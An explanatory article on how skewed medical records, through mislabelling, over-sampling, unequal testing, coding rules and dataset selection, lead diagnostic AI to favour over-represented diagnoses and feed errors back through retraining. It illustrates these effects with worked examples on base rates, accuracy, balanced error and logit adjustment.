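# Feedback loops from over-represented diagnoses in diagnostic AI

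## What the feedback loop is and what a diagnostic model learns

Diagnostic AI estimates which conditions a patient is likely to have, based on symptoms, test results or scans. Most of it learns from past medical records. If one condition appears too often in those records and a similar one too rarely, the software can learn that error, and clinicians who act on its output can repeat the error in new records. This becomes a feedback loop when developers train the next version on those records.

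A case from Ghana shows where such a loop can start. *Facility-based surveillance for emerging infectious diseases*, a 2017 study of rural hospitals, describes a man whom a hospital diagnosed with malaria and treated twice in one week. He then returned with suspected meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain that, like malaria, can begin with fever and headache. The doctors rejected meningitis and tentatively diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that follows liver failure. He died the day after admission, and the hospital recorded this as the cause of death without a laboratory test. One illness had entered the records as two cases of malaria and one of hepatic encephalopathy. Nobody knows what the man had, but if it was meningitis, the records include two false cases of malaria and omit a real case of meningitis. Over many patients, according to the study,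 such errors bias the data toward conditions that doctors already think are common and against unusual ones.

Software played no part in that. Now suppose a developer trains a diagnostic model on several years of such records. For a patient with fever and headache, the model will overestimate the probability of malaria and underestimate that of meningitis. A doctor sees malaria at the top of the list, prescribes antimalarial drugs and skips the lumbar puncture, a sampling of spinal fluid that could have revealed meningitis. The doctor records the diagnosis as malaria, and a year later the developer retrains the model on data that includes this record.

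The loop therefore needs skewed records, a model that learns the skew, clinicians who follow the model, and retraining on the resulting records. If clinicians ignore the output, the model does not change the records. If the developer never retrains the model, it can do the same harm every year, but it does not learn from its own effects. Even with all four, the skew gets worse only if clinicians using the model miss patients they would have caught without it. If the model only repeats mistakes they would have made anyway, the records stay as skewed as before.

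### What a label teaches

Developers usually build diagnostic models with supervised learning. They supply records of thousands of past patients, each with a set of findings (age, symptoms, blood results, perhaps an image) and a label, the diagnosis recorded for that patient. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels. The trained model then estimates how often patients with given findings received a particular label in these records. This estimate reflects how often they had the disease only to the extent that the labels are correct.

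Sometimes the labels are badly wrong. Alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency is an inherited disorder that can damage the lungs. *Impact of a clinical audit and feedback strategy*, a 2026 study, reports estimates that up to 80–90% of people with it have no diagnosis or the wrong one, most commonly chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or asthma. The COPD label may even be correct, since the deficiency can cause COPD, but the record leaves out the genetic cause. If a model were trained on records like these, most of its examples of the deficiency would not be labeled as such.

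In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 900 have malaria and 100 have meningitis. Their doctors recognise every case of malaria but record 40 of the meningitis cases as malaria.

| | Recorded as malaria | Recorded as meningitis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have malaria | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Have meningitis | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The base rate of a condition is how common it is in a group before anyone knows anything about the individual patient. Here the true base rate of meningitis is 10%, and the records put it at 6%. Base rates matter because they change what a symptom implies. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with influenza. Flu patients may cough just as much outside the flu season, but a cough is stronger evidence of flu during it. As a made-up example, suppose 80% of flu patients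 cough and 20% of everyone else does. When 5% of all patients have flu, a coughing patient has a 17% chance of having it. When 30% do, the chance is 63%. In the same way, a model that has learned too low a base rate for meningitis will underestimate the probability that a patient with a stiff neck has it.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a model or clinician correctly identifies. The doctors in the table find 60 of the 100 meningitis patients, so their sensitivity for meningitis is 60%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without a condition who are diagnosed with it. The doctors' false positive rate is 40% for malaria (40 out of 100) and zero for meningitis (0 out of 900).

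A model that has learned to copy these doctors perfectly also has a sensitivity of 60% for meningitis. But a developer who tests it against the records will find that it identifies all 60 recorded cases with no false positives, which is a perfect score. The test doesn't count the 40 missed patients as errors because the records also list them as not having meningitis.

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, has the same weakness. If a well-calibrated model gives 200 patients a 10% chance of a condition, about 20 of them will have it. A model that gave every patient in the table a 6% chance of meningitis would be exactly calibrated against the records, which contain 60 cases. But 100 of the patients have meningitis, so the true rate is 10% and the model's 6% estimate is too low.

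### Over-represented compared with what

A diagnosis is over-represented when its share of the training data exceeds its true share among the patients on whom clinicians will use the model. A diagnosis can be common without being over-represented. For example, if 70% of a clinic's patients with a cough have a cold, and 70% of the training labels are "cold", the two shares match, and a model that usually suggests a cold for these patients is working correctly.

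A rare disease can be heavily over-represented in training data, sometimes on purpose. Learning methods tend to work best with roughly equal numbers of patients with and without a condition, so developers may duplicate the rare cases or discard some of the common ones. A disease that affects one patient in 100 but fills half the training set has fifty times its true share. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) points out that, without a later correction, the system will tend to over-diagnose the rare condition.

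The comparison also depends on where and when clinicians use the model. Challen and colleagues expected a system for recognising skin cancer to do less well at screening the general population, because its developers had trained it on photographs of lesions that doctors had already chosen to biopsy. In the general population, both the lesions and the patients' level of risk are different. They also cite work on a model for acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) that produced more false positives as the condition became less common over the years. The training data had stayed the same, so the condition's share of it, once about right, had become too high.

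Over-representation is easier to define than to establish, because the true share of patients with a condition is often unknown, and the obvious place to look it up is the same set of records being checked.

### Missing diagnoses and missing patients

Much of the writing on bias in medical AI uses "under-represented" to mean too few patients from some group, rather than too few cases of a diagnosis. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) gives the example of melanoma, a skin cancer. Most models that predict it learned from images of light-skinned patients in the United States, Europe and Australia, and they perform worse on darker skin. The paper also describes an experiment with intensive-care records in which an imbalance between racial groups reduced a model's sensitivity for deaths in hospital to as low as 25%.

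A shortage of patients from one group is a different problem from the feedback loop, which starts with a skew between conditions and can arise even when a data set includes every group in the right proportion. The two problems need different remedies. More correctly labelled photographs of melanoma on dark skin should help a model that has seen too few, but more records from the Ghanaian hospital would not help a malaria model, because they would contain the same wrong labels.

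The two problems can coincide when doctors miss a condition more often in one group than in another. *Feedback loop failure modes in medical diagnosis* (2024), a summary of a research article by the patient-safety site pslhub, uses heart attacks as its example. Doctors more readily investigate men with "classic" symptoms than women with "atypical" ones, so heart attacks in women go undiagnosed and women are underrepresented in the evidence on heart attacks. A data set could contain as many women as men and still have this gap, because the women whose heart attacks were missed are recorded under other diagnoses.

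Incomplete records can produce a similar overlap. Cross and colleagues describe a hypothetical algorithm that ranks emergency patients for beds partly by their past diagnoses. If a patient's heart failure is recorded only at another hospital, the algorithm cannot distinguish that patient from one who never had heart failure, and it assigns a lower risk. Poorer patients are more likely to receive care at several institutions, so their records are more likely to be missing diagnoses.

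### From warning to simulation

Researchers described the loop in medicine before anyone had observed it there. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) noted that models that learn from existing practice can amplify its biases and pass them into future training data. At the time, the known examples came from predictive policing, where police use a model to send patrols to the places with the most recorded crime, and the patrols then record more crime there.

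A year later, Challen and colleagues described the best-known medical version, which they called the self-fulfilling prediction. In their example, a system predicts that certain cancer patients have a poor prognosis. Doctors give those patients palliative instead of curative treatment, the patients do badly, and their outcomes reinforce the system's prediction. They expected the problem mainly in systems that developers update very often or that learn continuously. The example was hypothetical, and they had no data on the problem.

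Their example concerns prognosis, and a wrong diagnosis is a little different. The cancer patients do die, so the new label is true, and the prediction helped make it true. If a model diagnoses malaria in a patient with meningitis, the error changes the patient's record but doesn't cause malaria. A spinal fluid test or an autopsy can therefore still show that the label is false, if someone orders one.

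The first simulation followed in 2020, when Adam and colleagues used a model's false alarms as labels in its next round of training and found that its false positive rate rose with successive updates. Later reviews routinely included the idea. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, from 2023, defines the feedback loop as clinicians accepting wrong recommendations and the algorithm relearning the same mistakes. That definition doesn't require skewed records at the start, so it would also cover a loop that began with any error of the model's own. In 2024, *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis*, the source of the heart attack example, described the same loop already operating in medicine without AI, in which studies of diagnosed cases shape what doctors believe about a disease, and those beliefs shape whom they diagnose next.

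### How widely hospitals use these tools

The newest national figures for the United States come from an American Hospital Association survey run between April and October 2025. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the whole country, and found that 81% of hospitals used AI of some kind. 69% used predictive AI, which sorts patients or gives them risk scores, and 77% used generative AI, which writes text.

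Hospitals' use of generative AI rose very quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI built into the electronic record in 2024. The closest comparable figure for 2025 is 61%. The trend in predictive AI is less clear. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reported 71% for 2024, but the 2025 survey worded the question differently, so its lower figure isn't evidence of a decline.

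In the 2025 survey, 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images and 54% used it for clinical decision support, both of which can influence a diagnosis. Other tools write parts of the patient record. The most common use, at 73%, was ambient documentation, which turns a recording of the consultation into a clinical note. In addition, 45% of hospitals had AI generate or suggest billing codes from the chart, and billing codes often serve as training labels. Written reports can also feed the loop. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) outlines a case in which the over-represented diagnosis is "normal". AI-assisted reports repeatedly give "no acute findings" for a patient with a subtle pneumothorax (a partly collapsed lung), and a later model trains on those reports.

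Individual doctors have also taken up AI. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, over 80% of 1,692 physicians reported using AI professionally, double the share in 2023. They used it mostly for documentation and summaries.

Chang and colleagues found that among hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, but only 57% had checked all or most of them for bias. How much protection these checks give depends on what the models are tested against. The copying model from the malaria example would pass if a hospital scored it against the hospital's own recorded diagnoses. These figures also don't show how many hospitals or vendors retrain their models on recent records, the step that completes the feedback loop.

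## How medical records come to over-count some diagnoses

Medical records were skewed long before hospitals used AI. A person decides whether to see a doctor, the doctor chooses which tests to order, a coder turns the doctor's conclusion into a billing code, and a research team picks which records to release. Each of these decisions can raise a diagnosis's share of the data above its true share. This over-counting can happen in two ways, which look identical in a simple count of labels.

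### Over-sampling and mislabelling

A data set over-samples a condition if it contains too many patients with it relative to other patients, even though every label is right. Mislabelling means that patients with one condition are labelled as having another.

In the malaria example, doctors recorded 40 of the 100 meningitis cases as malaria, so meningitis made up 6% of the labels instead of 10%. A research team could get the same 6% with every label correct if it included all 900 malaria patients but only 57 of the 100 with meningitis.

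| | Malaria mislabelled | Malaria over-sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled malaria | 940 | 900 |
| Labelled malaria but have meningitis | 40 | 0 |
| Labelled meningitis | 60 | 57 |
| Meningitis as a share of labels | 6% | 6% |

A developer who knows that the true share is 10% can count each meningitis record about 1.75 times during training. This solves the problem if malaria was only over-sampled and the 57 meningitis patients are typical of the 100. If the records are mislabelled, the same weighting brings meningitis to 10%, but 40 meningitis patients remain among the malaria examples, and the model still learns that findings like theirs mean malaria. Fixing that requires finding out what the 40 patients had.

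The 57 may well not be typical, though. If they are the sickest of the 100, weighting gives the model the right proportion of meningitis cases, but those cases are more severe than average. This is a common problem in medical data, because people who feel very ill are more likely to see a doctor.

### Who seeks care

*Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (2015) explains that the people recorded in surveillance databases during an epidemic are typically those with the most severe symptoms, who see a doctor, go into hospital or die. The case-fatality risk (the share of cases that end in death) is therefore usually higher among recorded cases than among everyone with the disease. Laboratory testing reduces this bias if it picks up mild cases, but can make it worse if doctors mainly test severe ones. All the corrections the paper reviews require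 another source of data to show how recorded cases compare with unrecorded ones.

Many COVID-19 infections went undiagnosed early in the pandemic. *Estimation of COVID-19 Period Prevalence and the Undiagnosed Population in Canadian Provinces* used a mathematical model of four large provinces from March to November 2020, and estimated that 2 to 6 times as many people had been infected as had been diagnosed. Among people aged 70 and over, an estimated 51% of infections in Quebec went undiagnosed, compared with 83% in British Columbia. German notification data probably leaned toward severe cases too. *Disease severity of the first COVID-19 wave in Germany* lists this as a limitation of its data but does not measure it.

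Whether a lack of mild cases in the training data matters depends on where people will use the model. A hospital that trains a model on its own admissions and uses it only for new admissions doesn't need data on people who stay at home. If the same model went into a symptom-checking app, it would have to assess many mild cases of a kind that was rare in its training data.

Sick people also generate more data once they are in the system. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records* (Perets, Stagno and colleagues, 2024), a review of 116 studies, describes this as "informative presence bias". A patient with chronic lung disease might visit a clinic thirty times while a healthy neighbour visits once. A data set that counts visits instead of patients would include the lung disease thirty times.

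The examples so far are all forms of over-sampling, but mild disease can also lead to wrong labels. Discover's *How Bias Can Creep into Health Care Algorithms and Data* gives the example of silent heart attacks, in which the patient feels a little tired or notices nothing. Without a diagnosis, the attack never enters the records from which AI systems learn. If the patient sees a doctor about the tiredness and is diagnosed with stress, the records also gain a false case of stress.

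### What doctors learn from the cases they diagnose

Doctors learn from these records too. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* uses four simulations to examine what happens when doctors take summaries of diagnosed cases at face value. Three cover how common a disease is, how it presents and who is at risk of it, and the fourth extends the analysis to a disease that gets worse over time. When doctors diagnose severe cases more readily than mild ones, mild cases drop out of the evidence, and doctors increasingly underestimate how common the disease is and how much its symptoms vary.

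As a hypothetical example, suppose 400 people have a disease, 100 of them severely and 300 mildly, and doctors recognise 90% of the severe cases and 30% of the mild ones. They record 180 cases, half of them severe, although the true share is a quarter. Textbooks based on these records then describe the disease as fairly rare and often severe. Doctors become less alert to mild cases and recognise only 20% of them, so the next set of records has 150 cases, 60% of them severe, even though the disease itself hasn't changed.

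Differences between groups of patients can grow in a similar way. If records show a disease more often in men than in women, men may really be at higher risk, women may have different symptoms, doctors may investigate men more readily, or several of these may be true. Doctors who attribute the whole difference to risk will look for the disease less in women and find even fewer cases among them. In the simulations, unequal rates of diagnosis could lead to growing errors and wider gaps in how early each group was diagnosed and treated. The article also warns against overcorrection when doctors take demographic characteristics into account.

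The simulations show that such a loop is possible under plausible assumptions, but not how common it is. The opposite happened with lupus, an autoimmune disease. In the mid-19th century, physicians knew it as rare and life-threatening. A century later, new technologies had helped them identify many more patients, and the disease turned out to be more varied and often milder than they had believed. Better tests can broaden doctors' understanding of a disease if doctors also test people who don't fit the existing description.

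### Who is tested

Reading thousands of charts by hand is very expensive, so developers often label their training data using laboratory results, such as bacteria growing in a blood sample. They often label untested patients negative, as if they did not have the condition. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, report that many models for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and for infections caught in hospital rely on this assumption. Developers usually justify it on the grounds that a model trained only on tested patients might work only for the small fraction of patients whom doctors test.

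Their analysis treats the recorded label as the product of two numbers:

recorded label = has the condition (1 or 0) × was tested (1 or 0)

A patient who has the condition but was not tested is labeled 1 × 0 = 0, the same as a healthy patient. The analysis assumes that tests are always right, so every wrong label belongs to an untested patient who has the condition.

Chang and colleagues define two kinds of inequality in testing. Disparate censorship means that doctors test two groups of patients at different rates overall: P₀(t) ≠ P₁(t), where P₀(t) and P₁(t) are the probabilities that a patient in group 0 or group 1 has the test. ("Censorship" is a statistical term for data that nobody observed.) Undertesting compares patients at the same risk r of having the condition. Group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 if

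∫ max(0, P₀(t|r) − P₁(t|r)) dr > 0

Within some range of risk, patients in group 1 are less likely to have the test than patients in group 0 with the same risk.

Disparate censorship and undertesting can each occur without the other. Suppose a clinic tests 40% of its older patients for heart disease and 10% of its younger ones. This is disparate censorship, but nobody is undertested if the older patients are at higher risk and any two patients at equal risk are equally likely to be tested. Another clinic might test 20% of both groups even though one is at much higher risk. This isn't disparate censorship, but patients in the higher-risk group may be less likely to be tested than patients at the same risk in the other group. Undertesting produces wrong labels only when some untested patients have the condition.

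### When unequal testing makes a model unequal

Chang and colleagues measure the effect on a model using the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC is 100% for a perfect model and 50% for guessing. The performance gap is the difference in AUC between the two groups. They also calculate a cross-group version, which compares patients with the condition in each group to patients without it in the other.

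Whether a gap appears depends on how the groups differ.

| Difference between the groups | Example | When a gap can appear |
|---|---|---|
| None | An idealised case | Never, even with undertesting |
| Their findings differ, but the same findings mean the same risk | One group has more high blood pressure | When doctors undertest the higher-risk group and miss cases |
| Their findings are alike, but the same findings mean different risks | Heart attacks that cause different symptoms in women and men | When doctors miss cases because their testing doesn't follow each group's own pattern of risk |

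If the groups don't differ at all, the model can't tell them apart, so it makes mistakes equally often in both. The gap is then zero, but the model may still make many mistakes.

If two groups of patients differ only in their findings, undertesting the higher-risk group does more damage because most of the people with the condition are in that group. If the same findings mean different risks in each group, the order in which doctors test patients matters. When doctors always test the highest-risk patients first, they miss mainly lower-risk patients, and the model can still learn to rank patients correctly. But if doctors look for men's typical heart attack symptoms in women, they will miss some of the women at highest risk, and the model learns the wrong ranking.

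The proofs rely on the strong assumptions that a patient's findings perfectly determine whether they have the condition and that doctors test everyone above a fixed threshold. When the groups' findings differ, the proofs also assume that risk scores follow a bell curve. Chang and colleagues expect these assumptions to hold partly in practice.

They then ran a simulation with 2,000 artificial patients, half in each group. Ten numerical findings determined each patient's risk score, and everyone who scored at least 5 had the condition. The simulated doctors tested every patient whose score reached the threshold for that patient's group, plus a random 5% of the rest. The researchers trained one model on the true conditions and another on the recorded labels, and checked both against the true conditions of 20,000 new patients. They repeated this 100 times.

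In the version where only the findings differed, the model trained on recorded labels had an AUC of 98.3% in the lower-risk group and 99.0% in the higher-risk group when testing missed nobody. The researchers then raised the testing threshold for the higher-risk group until its label error rate reached 68%. The AUC gap between the groups grew from 0.7 to 5.0 percentage points, and the cross-group gap grew from 3.9 to 16.6 points. When they undertested the lower-risk group instead, the AUC gap never rose above about 1 point, and the cross-group gap stayed between 4 and 6 points.

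Wrong labels in one group can harm patients in another. When the higher-risk group was most heavily undertested, AUC fell to 90.0% in that group but to 85.0% in the lower-risk group, even though the lower-risk group's labels were all correct. The model probably learned from wrongly labelled patients in the higher-risk group that moderate scores were harmless. It would then have ranked the lower-risk group's cases too low, because most of them have moderate scores.

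The gaps were much larger when the same findings indicated different risks in the two groups. In the most extreme case with four of the ten findings altered, AUC was 97.7% in the fully tested group and 71.0% in the undertested one. But heavy undertesting left a gap of 14.3 points even when the researchers altered none of the findings. According to the theory, this gap disappears as the amount of data grows without limit, but 2,000 patients were evidently too few.

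### Testing rates in a widely used hospital data set

Chang and colleagues also looked for unequal testing in MIMIC-IV, a public set of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center records that many medical AI researchers use. They compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients, and counted how many included each of nine common tests. The chest X-ray figures cover fewer admissions, from 2011 to 2016.

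| Test | White patients' admissions | Black patients' admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 73.71% | 68.20% |
| Blood count with white-cell types | 31.67% | 28.81% |
| Basic metabolic panel (blood salts, sugar, kidney function) | 71.26% | 63.72% |
| Blood cultures (infection) | 15.20% | 13.01% |
| Chest X-ray | 27.61% | 26.57% |
| Arterial blood gas (oxygen and acidity) | 13.75% | 10.42% |
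| Troponin T (heart damage) | 8.72% | 8.58% |
| BNP (heart failure) | 3.82% | 3.48% |
| D-dimer (blood clots) | 0.21% | 0.25% |

Black patients had lower rates for every test except D-dimer. The differences were statistically significant for all nine tests except troponin T and D-dimer. The largest relative difference was in arterial blood gas tests, which were about 24% less common in Black patients' admissions.

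These figures don't compare patients at equal risk, so they show disparate censorship but not undertesting, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. Confusing the two is apparently common in this field. Perets and colleagues excluded 45 articles from their review because the articles showed differences between patient groups without evidence that bias had caused them.

### From groups of patients to conditions

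Chang and colleagues compare groups of patients, whereas identifying an over-represented diagnosis involves comparing conditions. Applying their argument to conditions that doctors seldom test for is therefore an inference that their proofs and simulation do not cover.

Suppose that among 1,000 patients, 100 have condition A and another 100 have condition B. Doctors test 80 of the patients with A but only 20 of those with B, perhaps because the test for B is painful or expensive. If developers label untested patients as negative, the data will contain 80 cases of A and 20 of B, so A will appear four times as common as B even though the two are equally common.

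This problem might not affect AUC, which depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. A model could rank everyone perfectly for condition B and still have learned a base rate of 2% instead of 10%. Chang and colleagues' conditions for a zero gap therefore don't guarantee that a model has learned the right frequencies.

Their paper also describes a feedback loop in which a model underestimates the risk of undertested patients and doctors then test them even less. The simulation stops after one round of training, so it doesn't show whether the gap would grow. The simulation also treats a test result as a final diagnosis, but doctors often revise diagnoses later. Statistical methods can compensate for some missing tests, but they rely on assumptions about who went untested and why.

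### What coders record

Hospitals usually store diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The codes serve billing and official statistics as well as research, so the rules for choosing them don't always suit a developer who wants to know what was wrong with the patient.

Under US rules, for example, coders generally record a hospital patient's condition as confirmed even if the doctor called it "probable" or "suspected" at discharge. For an uncertain diagnosis at an outpatient visit, they record the symptoms instead. Training data drawn from inpatient codes therefore includes some suspected cases labelled as confirmed, while data from outpatient codes may show only a fever or a cough for such cases.

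A diagnosis code can also stay the same while the patients it describes change between hospitals, periods or coding systems, as Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*. Health organizations have widened the definitions of several common diseases, for example by changing the blood-test result that counts as abnormal, and reported cases have risen as a result. A data set that covers such a change mixes patients who met the old definition with others who met only the new one. The article is a viewpoint and doesn't estimate how many labels this affects.

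Some rare diseases have no code of their own in the World Health Organization's ICD-10. Alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, an inherited disorder that doctors often record as COPD or asthma, shares a code with other disorders of blood proteins. A developer who has only that code can't identify these patients, even when their doctors made the right diagnosis. The American version of ICD-10 gives the disease a separate code.

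*Theoretical Framework for the Study of Genetic Diseases Caused by Dominant Alleles* (2023) says that people commonly underestimate how widespread genetic diseases are, especially those that don't kill or that resemble other conditions. Patients with a mild disease may never see a doctor about it, so other conditions become over-represented in medical records. A disease that resembles another is more likely to be recorded as the wrong diagnosis.

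### What payers reward

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, pays hospitals a fixed amount for most admissions, based partly on the coded diagnoses. It also pays private insurers more for members whose records list more serious conditions. Hospitals and insurers therefore have a financial reason to look hard for certain diagnoses. These incentives existed before AI tools began writing notes and suggesting codes.

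Some of the extra codes are false, but payment can skew a data set even if every code is correct. Suppose 200 patients have a condition that raises the payment and 200 have one that does not. Coders who search the charts for the first condition might record 190 cases of it and only 120 of the second. To a developer using these records, the first condition would appear about 58% more common, although the two are equally common among the patients.

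This kind of skew is difficult to measure because an auditor would need to compare the codes with laboratory results, prescriptions or the doctor's notes, which also have gaps. A patient with a diabetes code but no blood-sugar test on file might have a false diagnosis, or might have had the test at another hospital.

### Diagnoses that accumulate

Old diagnoses in a patient's record can also influence new ones. *Scaling injustice* (Akinlade, 2026) discusses dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. It cites an average of 6 to 12 years before patients receive this diagnosis, during which they are given several wrong ones. The article opens with a patient who has had six diagnoses in eight years, including major depression, bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder.

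A patient who is misdiagnosed several times could add several examples of common disorders to a training set before adding one of the disorder they have. The labels also aren't independent, because each new clinician reads the old notes and may start with the same doubts. A developer who treats repeated diagnoses of depression as repeated confirmation would count one mistake several times. Akinlade's article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often this happens in AI training data.

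### Which data researchers publish

Many developers work with data that others have released, and choosing what to release adds a further skew. For example, researchers have published very large collections of chest X-rays. *CXR-LT 2024* (2025) describes a competition built on 377,110 images from MIMIC-CXR, each with one or more of 45 labels. The labels have a long-tailed distribution, in which a few are very common and many are rare.

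An imbalance like this may be accurate, since some findings really are rare. But the images can't show how rare a finding is among all patients, because they include only patients whose doctors ordered an X-ray.

The label list itself can also create errors. The original data had 14 labels, including "No Finding", which meant that none of the others applied. When the competition organisers expanded the list to 26, some images marked "No Finding" could show one of the 12 new abnormalities. The organisers eventually replaced the label with "Normal". If they had kept the old one, a model could have learned to call some abnormal X-rays clear, even if every original label had been correct under the old list.

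According to *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), the 2026 competition used more than 145,000 X-rays from two collections. Most of the common conditions came from PadChest, and the organisers added images from the US National Institutes of Health partly to include rare findings that PadChest lacked. Combining the collections gives a model more to learn from, but the proportions of each condition depend on how many images the organisers took from each source, so they don't reflect the patients of any real hospital.

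The organisers also chose which findings to count. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) lists 30 for the main task, 20 from earlier competitions and 10 added to cover common abnormalities better. The training labels came from radiologists' written reports. For part of the evaluation data, the organisers selected 3,020 images that radiologists had labelled directly, all with at least one of the 30 findings. This excluded images whose only abnormality was not on the list, so this part of the evaluation can't show what a model does with them.

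### How a psychiatric data set was narrowed down

In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they selected the notes for Safe-Psych, a set of psychiatric notes for testing language models. They started with more than 100,000 clinical notes from a Romanian hospital, written between 2010 and 2025, and kept 1,048.

| Stage of selection | Notes remaining |
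|---|---|
| Initial collection | Over 100,000 |
| After removing children, chronic-care departments, non-psychiatric cases and admissions with inconsistent diagnoses | About 20,000 |
| After keeping notes that mentioned psychiatric and psychological examinations | About 6,000 |
| After ordering the notes by length and taking the first group | 1,100 |
| After removing unusual or potentially identifying cases | 1,048 |

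Each step had a sensible purpose, but several probably changed the mix of diagnoses. The researchers removed admissions where the diagnosis on arrival didn't match the one at discharge, because a mismatch can reflect drug use or an administrative error. But it can also occur when doctors find that their first diagnosis was wrong, so this filter may have favoured patients who were easy to diagnose. Selecting records by length favours patients whose doctors wrote a lot about them.

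More unusual cases are harder to publish without identifying the patient, so public data will tend to under-represent the kinds of cases developers already have the fewest of. Presacan and colleagues, for example, excluded some rare and violence-related cases because readers might have recognised the patients.

In the final set, depression and schizophrenia-related disorders are among the most frequent diagnoses. About 77% of the patients are women, and the researchers don't know why. Two psychiatrists read every note and assigned new diagnoses to use as labels instead of the hospital's original ones, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. Any remaining skew therefore comes mainly from which patients are in the set, and much less from old mistakes in the hospital's records.

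The new labels are more reliable for some diagnoses than for others. When both psychiatrists thought a note contained enough information for a diagnosis, they chose exactly the same code 79.9% of the time. When at least one of them chose moderate recurrent depression, both did in 92.4% of cases. For unspecified acute psychotic disorder, the figure was 36.7%. Collecting more notes on acute psychosis would give a model more examples, but two psychiatrists would disagree on many of the labels.

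## How a model turns recorded frequencies into missed diagnoses

An example with two conditions and one finding shows how strongly a model can favor an over-represented diagnosis and when a developer can correct this bias.

Of 100 patients, 70 have condition A and 30 have condition B. A particular symptom or test result occurs in 30% of patients with A and 80% of patients with B.

| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
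|---|---|---|---|
| Have A | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Have B | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Of the 45 patients with the finding, 24 have B, so the probability of B given the finding is 24/45, or 0.53. Bayes' rule gets the same answer from the base rates and the frequency of the finding in each condition:

P(B | finding) = P(B) × P(finding | B) ÷ [P(B) × P(finding | B) + P(A) × P(finding | A)]

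= 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.53

Now suppose the training data over-sample A, so that it makes up 90% of the cases. Every label is right, and the finding is still present in 30% of A cases and 80% of B cases. Only the base rates in the formula change:

0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.23

Some models report only the top-ranked diagnosis. With the true base rates, such a model would report B for everyone with the finding, correctly for 24 of the 30 B patients and wrongly for 21 of the A patients. With the skewed base rates, A ranks above B even when the finding is present, so the model reports A for all 100 patients and misses all 30 who have B.

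The drop from 24 to none happens all at once. The model ranks B first for patients with the finding as long as B makes up more than about 27% of the training cases. B's true share is 30%, so a data set with 73% A instead of 70% is enough to make the model miss every B patient. If the model reported probabilities instead, its probability of B for patients with the finding would fall only from 0.53 to just under 0.50.

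Stronger evidence would make the model less likely to miss B. If the finding occurred in only 3% of A patients, a patient with the finding would still have a 0.75 probability of B in the data with 90% A. Over-representation is most harmful when two conditions look alike, as malaria and meningitis can in their first days.

### What overall accuracy hides

Overall accuracy, the share of patients whose diagnosis is right, hardly registers this failure.

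| | Reports B when the finding is present | Always reports A |
|---|---|---|
| B patients caught | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Accuracy among the real patients | 73% | 70% |
| Accuracy on data with 90% A | 71% | 90% |
| Balanced error | 25% | 50% |

The model that never finds B is only 3 points less accurate than the other model on real patients. If a developer tests both on data with the same skew as the training data, the model that never finds B looks 19 points more accurate.

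The last row of the table is balanced error, which *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) uses for data with many rare labels. It is the average of the error rates for each condition, so B counts as much as A however few B patients there are. A model that always reports A gets every A patient right and every B patient wrong, so its balanced error is 50%. Over-sampling A doesn't affect balanced error, but wrong labels do.

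### Correcting the base rate

The correction is easiest to see in odds, which are a probability divided by its complement. In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication: the odds of B given the finding equal the base-rate odds of B times 0.8/0.3, the ratio of the finding's frequency in B to its frequency in A. Over-sampling changes the base-rate odds and leaves that ratio alone. A developer who knows the true base rate can therefore swap one for the other:

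corrected odds = model's odds × (true base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds)

The model's output can be corrected without retraining. The true base-rate odds of B are 30/70 and the training odds are 10/90, and dividing the first by the second gives a multiplier of 3.86. The model's probability of 0.23 for B corresponds to odds of 0.30. Multiplying by 3.86 gives odds of 1.14, or a probability of 0.53, which makes B the most likely diagnosis again.

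Logit adjustment is a version of the same idea for neural networks that choose among many labels. A logit is the raw score that a network computes for each label before converting the scores to probabilities. Menon and colleagues subtract a term that is larger for common labels:

adjusted score = score − τ × log(training share)

With τ set to 1, this amounts to dividing each probability by the label's share of the training data. This treats all conditions as equally common, as minimising balanced error requires, but they aren't equally common among patients. In the example, it would rank B first with a probability of 0.73, which is too high. To correct this to 0.53, the developer would also have to add the logarithm of each condition's true share. Menon and colleagues leave τ adjustable because neural networks' probabilities are often inaccurate. They also describe a way to build the adjustment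 into training.

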